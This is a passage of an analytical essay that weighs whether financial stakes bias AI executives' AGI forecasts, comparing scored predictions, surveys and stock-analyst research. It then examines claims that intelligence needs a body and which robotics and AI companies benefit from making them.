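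A company that sincerely feared AI could accept that argument. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its revenue had grown about 90-fold by the end of 2025, which made the promise far more expensive to keep. Anthropic adopted the new policy on February 24, the day it made an early version of Mythos available to its staff. This may be a coincidence, since Anthropic judged the risks from Mythos to be low and might not have had to pause under the old policy.

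Suppose that a sincere company would have had a 50% chance of dropping the promise in these circumstances and an insincere one a 90% chance. Someone who had been undecided about Anthropic should then lower their belief in its sincerity from 50% to

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 36%.

These percentages are guesses, and the disclosed training error would push the estimate back up. The change does more damage to Anthropic's remaining promises, because the company has shown that it may revise a commitment before keeping it requires a sacrifice.

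## Have people with money at stake forecast worse than others?

Whether a company keeps its promises is evidence of its sincerity, but a forecast can turn out right or wrong whether or not the forecaster is sincere. If money distorts forecasts of AI, people who profit from early dates should tend to predict things too soon, and more so than people with nothing to gain. Anyone can check this once the predicted dates have passed. Economists have run the same kind of test for decades on people who recommend shares.

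### What stock analysts' records show

An investment bank earns fees when it sells a company's new shares to the public. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors whether to buy those shares, and a negative recommendation could lose the bank a client. Analysts at other banks cover the same company without that conflict. An economist can therefore compare both groups' forecasts with the later share price to see who was right.

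In a 1999 study, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared analysts' recommendations of American companies that had recently gone public. Shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold them did worse than shares recommended by analysts elsewhere. The same banks did better when they recommended companies that were not their clients, which suggests that the gap was not due to worse analysts. Part of the gap may still not come from the conflict of interest, because a company may choose the bank whose analysts already like it most.

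Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found in 1998 that analysts with a conflict of interest gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. Companies report earnings every few months, so an analyst who inflates a client's earnings forecast is soon visibly wrong, while a forecast of long-term growth takes years to check. Predictions of when AGI will arrive are much more like forecasts of long-term growth.

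Investors partly allowed for analysts' conflicts of interest. When a conflicted analyst rated a stock "hold", its price fell further than after a "hold" from an independent analyst, presumably because investors took the conflicted analyst's rating to mean "sell".

A conflict of interest can also come with better information. John Jacob, Steve Rock and David Weber reported in 2008 that analysts at investment banks forecast short-term earnings more accurately than analysts at firms with no banking business. Banks could afford better analysts and more research, which outweighed any bias in that kind of forecast.

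### Why the same test is harder for AI

An analyst follows many companies, some of them clients and some not, so economists can compare the same analyst's behavior with and without a conflict of interest. They can't make that comparison for Amodei, because he owns shares in the only AI industry there is to forecast. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasts of its arrival also can't be checked repeatedly, as earnings forecasts can be every quarter.

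The head of an AI company has more money at stake than a bank analyst, and more inside knowledge. They may own shares worth billions of dollars, and they have seen models that outsiders will not see for months. Executives can also help their own forecasts come true, for example by telling engineers to let AI write the company's code.

Executives' financial stake and their inside knowledge could both lead them to forecast earlier dates than outsiders do, and the two effects can't be separated until the outcome is known. Suppose executives expect an achievement in 6 months and outside experts expect it in 36. If it happens after 12 months, the executives were 6 months too early and the outsiders 24 months too late, so most of the gap came from what the outsiders did not know. If it happens after 36 months, the whole gap came from the executives' error.

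Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, conclude that too few forecasts about AGI have come due for anyone to check forecasters' calibration, meaning whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They treat money as a source of both information and trouble. Large investments are "informed bets by actors with skin in the game", but forecasting institutions should be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. They also point out that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often disagree widely about dates. A shared employer clearly doesn't dictate a forecast. (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the review under the researchers' direction, so products of those companies helped to write the call for independence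 from them.)

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

The broadest recent comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It reviews forecasts by company leaders, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who now writes a newsletter about AGI, is a member of the panel.

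| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most: about 3 hours of an expert's work | Reached in spring 2026 |
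| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and economic output | Most: not yet | Not yet |

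The worst miss was the forecast about mathematics problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous puzzles that each carry a $1 million prize. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date 28 years too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is only about 6% a year. Todd's own figure was 7% by the end of 2027.

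One reason for these misses had nothing to do with money. Todd admits he did not fully appreciate how test scores grow. A score that starts at 2% and doubles each period reaches 64% after five periods. Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points each period would predict only 12%. Todd also put too much weight on the possibility that progress would slow to its pre-2024 pace.

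According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

So the leaders' errors leaned in the direction we would expect from their interests, but were smaller than most other people's. This resembles what Jacob, Rock and Weber found for bank analysts. We can't tell how much the leaders' interests reduced their accuracy, because we don't know how well people with the same information but no shares would have done.

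I would not rely heavily on Todd's ranking. The panel members gave numerical answers to fixed questions, while company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, so a scorer has much more freedom in deciding what the leaders meant. Todd also has a position to defend, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI executives' hype. His review suggests those critics were wrong. To his credit, he also reports that his own forecasts were too slow.

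The bigger problem is that the questions were not independent. The same model improvements raised the mathematics scores, the programming scores and the revenue, so the table is closer to one observation than to seven. When progress is fast, the most optimistic forecasters will look best, whatever the reasons for their optimism. If AI had stalled in 2025, company leaders might have come last.

Superforecasters expected the slowest progress in the early surveys, but that has also changed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, slightly earlier than experts, who expected this by 2030.

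Kokotajlo, who had already left OpenAI, and several others outside the large AI companies wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that described a fast path to AGI. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario described. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, so a person did not need to work for an AI company, or to profit from its sales, to expect progress this fast.

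### Famous predictions that have come due

Lists of individual predictions give almost the opposite impression from Todd's review. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, graded public statements about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* and found that most had overestimated AI. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists one hit and four misses among its settled predictions. Some of the best-known cases are in the table, with outcomes as of December 2026.

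| Speaker | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Mostly false |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | In 2025, "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Disputable; the Ledger calls it a miss |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | False by September 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | In 2026, AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" | True, but far too cautious |
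| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" are likely "in the next one year" | Largely right, perhaps a few months late |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a set of ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct |
| Gary Marcus | Schmidt's forecast about mathematics was "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | AI would probably still fail at word puzzles that are easy for people | Wrong, by her own verdict |

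Marcus's ten tasks overlap with the tests he had offered Musk. They come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus was right about the first year of the bet and wrong about mathematics, so his record is mixed, like the executives'.

Readers of jessicata's list argued about how to grade Amodei's prediction about code. He did not say whether he meant lines of code, useful code, or code written at Anthropic. Lines are a poor measure because a program can produce millions of useless ones. By June 2026, nine months after his deadline, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted. If he meant Anthropic, he was too early by at least nine months, but he correctly predicted a change that many programmers thought absurd at the time.

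Altman's sentence can hardly be false, since he said only that AI agents "may" join the workforce. Companies did use agents in 2025, mainly for programming, although the agents were not yet doing whole jobs. The Ledger's verdict is defensible if "join the workforce" means working like an employee, but harsh if it means doing some paid work.

In 2024 Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure". In Davos in January 2026, he gave 2027 as the latest date for AI smarter than any human. His definitions varied a little, but he moved the final deadline back by a year each time. An honest person could do this once or twice after a disappointment, but someone who always says "next year" gives listeners very little information.

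Whether a prediction counts as correct can also depend on its exact wording. In a comment on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader recalled that Amodei had predicted something that sounded a lot like AGI within two or three years. The reader concluded that incentives make statements by company leaders "a weak data point". In the August 2023 interview, Amodei had said that talking to a model for an hour might soon be like talking to "a generally well educated human". By 2026 that was true or nearly true, but he had not predicted that AI would be able to do everything such a person can.

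Grading a prediction only as true or false also hides how close it was. Aidan McLau, an AI engineer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the prediction counts as a miss on jessicata's list. But AI solved one about nine months after his deadline, while the typical researcher had expected that in 2054.

#### Why two scorecards disagree

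The lists and Todd's review can both be accurate because they sample different people. Suppose 100 forecasters guess how long some achievement will take, their guesses are spread evenly between 1 and 10 years, and it takes 3. About 78 of them guessed too late. But if reporters quote only the ten boldest, whose guesses lie between 1 and 1.9 years, every quoted prediction will be too early. The AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", and jessicata acknowledges a similar selection effect, since people who make striking near-term predictions usually expect AI to be impressive.

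Executives appear on these lists more often than other people, partly because they make more bold statements and partly because the press reports what they say. Their failed predictions are therefore easier to find than those of a cautious professor who privately expected nothing to happen. Sceptics' errors also often go unnoticed, because a claim that AI will not do something "any time soon" sets no date by which it can be checked.

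### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

In March 2025 Anthropic gave the US government an unusually specific forecast. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface that a person uses for digital work, reason on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control physical equipment. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as apparently the only AI company with an official date for AGI, and gives reasons to doubt the forecast.

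Even this forecast leaves room for argument in the next few months. One reader of jessicata's list observed that a prizewinner's discovery usually takes years, whereas Anthropic's forecast covers only work lasting up to weeks. If so, AI could meet the forecast without making a prizeworthy discovery. The recent results in mathematics help Anthropic's case, but "most disciplines" also includes biology, where experiments take time regardless of the scientist's ability.

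An investor's forecast is harder to score. Nathan Benaich of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital publishes an annual report on AI with predictions for the next year. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich doesn't define AGI. Benaich does grade his own predictions, which few investors do. Of his ten predictions from the year before, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. His accuracy was therefore between 20% and 70%, depending on how much credit the partly correct ones get. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't be used to grade "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

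#### The expert panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human worker. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

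News reports can easily misstate these dates, because the panel gave them on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Combining the two answers gives a rough overall chance of AGI by 2050 of

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The experts' dates also imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is an approximation, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

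Strictly, the question was when most members of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Similar wording led the institute to misreport an earlier survey. It said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but readers pointed out that the panel had estimated what share of its members would choose that scenario as the best match. If everyone expects 23% of their colleagues to choose it, the chance that it happens could be far from 23%. The institute corrected the post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the underlying report.

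Legg gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, while the panel's forecast is 2050. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to match a typical person and the panel's has to beat a top professional in every field. I doubt that the definitions explain all 22 years, and Murphy and colleagues likewise found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The panel may have changed its forecast since it last answered the question in spring 2026, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem.

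#### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A survey of people inside an AI company should help separate the effect of having money at stake from the effect of being better informed. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

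The second gap is partly due to the jobs people do. Many people at Anthropic write software, which AI does well, while the American workforce includes cleaners, nurses and roofers. Experience using AI matters too. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 adults gave similar descriptions of what AI could already do. They disagreed about the future, where one would expect both wishful thinking and knowledge of unreleased models to affect their answers. Anthropic published the results ten days before its prospectus, so its staff also had an unusually good reason to feel optimistic.

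Comparing employees within one company could better separate the effects of inside information and financial stake. Anthropic employs researchers who work with unreleased models and other people, such as accountants, who may rarely see them. Both groups own shares. If inside information explains the optimism, the researchers should expect faster progress than the accountants, and if the shares explain it, the two groups should agree. The comparison would still be imperfect, because researchers choose their work partly based on what they already believe.

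#### Surveys of researchers

According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76% of the 475 respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Their view can't be judged yet, and perhaps never will be. If AGI arrives through a mixture of larger models and new methods, both sides could say they expected it.

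An older and larger survey shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Critics of the companies can therefore cite the later date, and defenders the earlier one, from the same survey.

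The most direct comparison would be between the AGI dates forecast by people in industry and in academia, but surveys seldom publish these separately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) separates the two groups, but it asked 111 people when they *wanted* AGI to arrive, not when they expected it. Only about 18 of them worked in industry, and those respondents disagreed with one another about how fast to develop AGI.

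### Why being right about tests is not being right about AGI

Company leaders and their supporters now have better short-term forecasting records than many of their critics. This would strongly support their AGI dates if the people who predict test results well were also the ones who expect AGI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides some evidence on this from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts around the start of 2025. Most followed AI closely, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

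| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

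People who expected AGI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate overall. The later group did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The accuracy of people's 2025 forecasts was therefore almost no help in deciding which group was right about AGI.

People can agree about test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has put his median date for AGI at around 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well a high score predicts a machine's ability to do real work, so they could both forecast scores perfectly and still disagree about AGI. Test problems are clear, separate and quick to mark. A research project may run for months, with vague aims and a lot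 of old code, and its managers may not know for a year whether it has succeeded.

Erdil's position also doesn't fit well with the idea that money decides such forecasts. He co-founded an AI company, yet he expects AGI later than many people who have no company.

Revenue seems like better evidence because customers pay for useful work. The forecasters in AI Digest's survey underestimated it badly, and an outdated starting figure explains only a little of this. The survey gave them a revenue of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Had they started from $6.4 billion and used the top of their usual growth range, a threefold increase, they would have predicted $19.2 billion. That corrects

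(19.2 − 16) ÷ (30.4 − 16) ≈ 22%

of the error. Customers really did want AI much more than its admirers had expected. But they would also pay a great deal for a system that did half of an office job well and could not learn the other half.

Forecasts made during 2026 have mostly underestimated AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a researcher recalls predictions from mid-January about the year's progress. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks already looked too conservative. The researcher later decided that AI had also disproved a prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found on checking that the case was less clear. If even well-informed people keep underestimating AI, their AGI dates may also be too late. This is a fair argument for earlier dates, though not for any particular year, and it applies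 equally to forecasters with and without something to sell.

Better tests would ask about things on which people who forecast early dates disagree with those who forecast late ones, such as economic growth. Sacher and colleagues fed their survey answers into Anthropic's economic model. According to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the median staff member's answers imply American economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, while the median adult's imply 5.4%. Government statisticians, who have no shares in Anthropic, will publish the real figure.

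## Does intelligence need a body, and who gains from saying so?

An economy that grew by 17% a year would probably need machines to build, carry and repair things as well as write software. Many robot makers expect to supply those machines, and some also say that AI can't become generally intelligent without a body. Statements like this often mix four claims, which need different evidence:

- The mind claim: nothing can have a mind without having a body.
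- The learning claim: a system can become generally intelligent only by learning from physical interaction.
- The definition claim: AGI includes physical work, so a system that can't do physical work isn't AGI.
- The market claim: physical work is the largest market for AI.

Only the market claim is openly commercial, but the learning claim can also help companies raise money. If the learning claim is true, a company with thousands of robots will have an advantage in building AI for offices too, so investors should value the company at more than its robot business is worth. The market claim doesn't depend on the learning claim, because robots could be the largest market even if a model learned everything it needed from text and video.

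### The research case

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus set out an early version of the argument that intelligence needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people recognise a chair partly by knowing how bodies tire and how they bend to sit, and that nobody could write all of that down as rules. He was largely right about rules, but today's models, which have no bodies, recognise chairs after training on huge numbers of pictures. Dreyfus could reply that these models still don't understand what chairs are for. That reply defends the claim about minds, which a test of chair recognition can't settle.

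Rodney Brooks built robots based on a similar idea. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that seeing and moving were hard to evolve, and that language and reasoning would be fairly simple to add afterwards. His robots had no central model of their surroundings. One layer of simple controls steered them away from obstacles, another made them wander, and further layers added goals. One robot, Herbert, roamed MIT's offices collecting empty drinks cans.

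AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models write software and solve famous mathematical problems, while robots still struggle with laundry. Brooks was therefore right that movement is hard, but wrong to expect that it had to come first. He submitted the paper in 1987, three years before he co-founded iRobot, so the company can't explain his view. He is now chief technology officer of another robotics firm, Robust AI, and has not softened much. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he told the journalist Samuel Greengard, as quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*

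Some experimental evidence supports the learning claim. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) linked pairs of kittens in a carousel, so that one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked learned to avoid a steep drop and to put out their paws as a surface came closer. The carried kittens caught up within days once they could move freely. The experiment shows that kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight, but it doesn't show that abstract thinking, such as mathematics, depends on movement. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy never walk, yet they generally develop normal intelligence. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence requires a lot of movement, but not against the idea that it requires a body, because these children still see, hear and feel.

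Research on embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain, includes work on how bodies simplify control. The roboticist Cecilia Laschi gives the example of a knee, which bends to absorb uneven ground without the brain calculating anything (New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?*). This is a good reason to build robots with flexible joints. The same article quotes Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich, who observes that brains have always developed in bodies that must survive. That is true of every brain we know, but a machine may not need a body to be intelligent, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings even though every flying animal flaps at least some of the time.

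In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) update these ideas. They object that language models learn from a fixed collection of data, and propose agents that perceive, act, remember and keep learning. They draw on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, in which a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions and sensations match. They admit that their plan needs a new theory of learning and better hardware. All three worked for the technology company Huawei, but their claim that embodiment is the next step towards AGI is more modest than most sales pitches. Their argument leaves out the possibility that an agent could act and keep learning inside a computer, for example by running programs and observing the results.

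*Embodied Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier failures, including the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation project, as part of the background to the turn towards embodied AI. But those projects relied mainly on symbols and explicit rules, and language models later succeeded at many of the same tasks without a body. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels on the way to "embodied AGI". Using this separate term avoids part of the dispute, because it leaves open whether a system without a body could be AGI of another kind.

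### What today's speakers sell

Jensen Huang mainly makes the market claim. "The next wave of AI is physical AI," he said in a 2024 speech quoted in the Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming*. This predicts what the industry will build next, and doesn't argue that minds need bodies. Nvidia sells chips for training robot models, software for simulating factories and small computers that go inside robots. It also supplies many developers of language models, so it earns money whether or not the learning claim is true. Huang has run Nvidia since its founding in 1993, so there is no record from before he ran the company to compare with what he says now.

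In January 2025 Nvidia described manufacturing and logistics as $50 trillion industries that physical AI would transform. That figure is the size of the industries, not the amount they could spend on robots. Wages are a better guide. The world economy produces about $112 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive about 52% of income, or roughly $58 trillion. If knowledge work costs $35 trillion, the rough estimate from the forum debate about AI revenue, then all other work costs about

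$58 trillion − $35 trillion = $23 trillion.

On these figures the market claim is false. More people do physical work, but many of them earn little, and a robot has to cost less than they do. Robots could also do unpaid work at home, which the same organisation valued at $11 trillion in 2018. Adding it would make the two markets nearly equal, though few households would pay the full value of their own housework. Another difficulty, from the Financial Times column, is that better AI doesn't by itself provide cheaper motors, a sense of touch or longer-lasting batteries.

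#### World-model companies

By June 2026, entrepreneurs who saw too many limits in language models were turning to world models, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li are the two best-known researchers among them, and neither says that AI needs a body.

LeCun left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. He thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and he now has a financial interest in this view. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his project when he warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. But he had published a plan for world models in 2022, more than three years before he left Meta. In that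 paper he wrote that people and animals learn an enormous amount by watching, with remarkably little interaction. So his version of the learning claim is that AI needs rich data about the world, which could come from video.

LeCun supports this with a calculation he has often used in talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second:

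16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison shows how much children see, but bytes are a poor measure of what children learn, because most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before. People born blind receive none of this data and are no less intelligent, although they get plenty of other information through touch and hearing. Leading language models now also train on images, so they no longer fit LeCun's description of systems trained only on text.

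Li co-founded World Labs in 2024 to work on what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. On September 28, 2026, the chip maker AMD announced that it would buy the company for about $8.2 billion in shares and make her its chief scientist (Dina, 2026, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*). The purchase strengthens AMD in its competition with Nvidia (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*).

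In an interview recorded before the announcement, Li argued that intelligence began with perception rather than language, about 500 million years ago, when trilobites first sensed light (AGI 2050's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026)). Brooks's similar argument has the same weakness, since engineers don't have to follow the order of evolution. In another interview from before the deal, she said that spatial intelligence does not have to be embodied, and that embodied intelligence is not limited to robots because people can have it through glasses and headsets (智能纪元AGI's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026)). Her position suits a company that generates virtual spaces and doesn't make robots. 钛媒体's *“AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水* reports her view in December that language models alone will never produce real robots, a claim about robots rather than general intelligence.

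Li's interest in bodies also predates her company. In 2021 she and Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese and Surya Ganguli published an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved different body shapes. Creatures whose bodies had evolved on varied terrain learned new tasks faster than those whose bodies had evolved on flat ground, but the tasks were all physical, such as climbing a slope or pushing a box.

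#### Robot bodies and robot brains

Sergey Levine comes closer to making the learning claim in full. In 2024 he co-founded Physical Intelligence, which trains general models to control robots. The next year he argued in an essay that simulations and videos of people are poor substitutes for data from real robots, which is the kind of data his company collects. But he was already acting on this belief by 2016, when he and his colleagues at Google published a study in which up to 14 robot arms learned from more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects. His record is good evidence that he is sincere but weak evidence that he is right, because people who already thought robots should learn by doing were the most likely to found such a company.

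Robot companies don't all have the same commercial interests, as became clear after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Users soon found that Astra could move robot arms directly, without a specialised robot model. This threatened companies that build models to control robots, but it could help companies that build robot bodies, because a good body is more useful when a model that can control it is available separately.

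In August, Wang Xingxing of Unitree, a company best known for its robot bodies, said that humanoids were still years from their ChatGPT moment. By late October he was saying that his biggest mistake had been to believe in AI too little, and that GPT-7 might solve embodied intelligence in 2027, according to 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*. Unitree's shares rose more than 70% in the last two weeks of October (定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026)). DoNews' *具身大脑行业迎来“终极反派”* reports an argument by Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of the robot maker AgiBot, that intelligence will have to end up in a reliable body whether or not general models take over robot control. That position is commercially safe for a maker of robot bodies in either case.

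Founders of brain companies stressed what Astra could not do. Xu Huazhe, whose company tested Astra, called complex physical contact the last position that robotics firms could hold. Wang Qian, who runs another brain company, said that to control robots well, OpenAI or Anthropic would also have to collect physical data and deal with hardware, which would make them just another robotics company. Both men had an obvious reason to reassure investors. But Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of a world-model company, told the same conference that firms like his had only one or two years to meet expectations (母, 2026, *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*). This is awkward for a founder to admit, so it deserves more weight than the reassurances.

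#### The opposite claim

Companies that sell language models benefit if AI does not need a body. They can sell subscriptions today, without building factories or waiting for robots to gather experience, and AGI is closer if its definition leaves out physical work. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a system that "does not have a physical embodiment", although it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This definition suits Anthropic, just as one that included housework would suit the robot maker 1X.

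OpenAI once trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, but by 2021 it had closed its robotics team and concentrated on language models. According to 徐's article, OpenAI leased 200,000 square feet in the San Francisco Bay Area for robotics in March 2026 and sharply increased its robotics hiring that September. The earlier choice fits a belief that AGI does not need a body, and the new spending fits a compatible belief that robots are a good business.

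### What AI has done without a body

The mathematics and software that AI produced in 2026 are the strongest evidence against the simple form of the learning claim. A system that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades can reason in at least one demanding field, and it didn't need to learn physical skills first. These results aren't evidence about the market for physical work. They also can't refute the definition claim, because anyone may define AGI to include physical tasks such as cooking. The only question is whether that definition is useful. One drawback is that it would imply a paralysed physicist lacks general intelligence, unless directing other people's hands counts as physical work.

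Defenders of embodiment can reasonably reply that language models borrow their experience from people with bodies, whose knowledge of weight, distance and cause is in the text they wrote. Levine made this argument in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), comparing the models to prisoners who see only shadows of the world, the shadows being what human thought leaves on the internet. He expects such models to be good at copying human skills and poor at acquiring new ones from experience. New proofs by language models count against part of this, since nobody had written them down for a model to copy. But a computer can check each step in mathematics, which is rarely possible in the physical world.

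If the borrowing argument is right, AI depends on people having had bodies but doesn't need one of its own. This is a much weaker claim than most robot companies need, because they can't raise money from investors for experience that anyone can get from books.

One could test the stronger claim by adding physical data to a language model and seeing whether it gets better at anything else. Danny Driess and colleagues at Google did something close to this in 2023 with PaLM-E, a set of language models that they trained further on images and robot data. The models' general knowledge helped the robots, but the extra training made the models worse at generating language. The smallest model lost about 87% of its performance, and the largest about 4%. The researchers added the physical data to models already trained on language, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if such data were included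 from the start.

### Language models at the controls

In 2022, a defender of the view that intelligence needs a body said the strongest case against it would be a model trained on text and images, with no robot data, that could operate any robot as well as a person with a remote control. Four years later, general models had begun to approach parts of this.

As late as July 2026, AI models were still poor at controlling robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of simulated and real robots. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, but the models could issue only 0.2 to 0.4. Most attempts at direct control failed even when the researchers paused the simulation to give the models time to respond. The models did much better when they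 gave general instructions to a separate program that had already been trained to move the robot.

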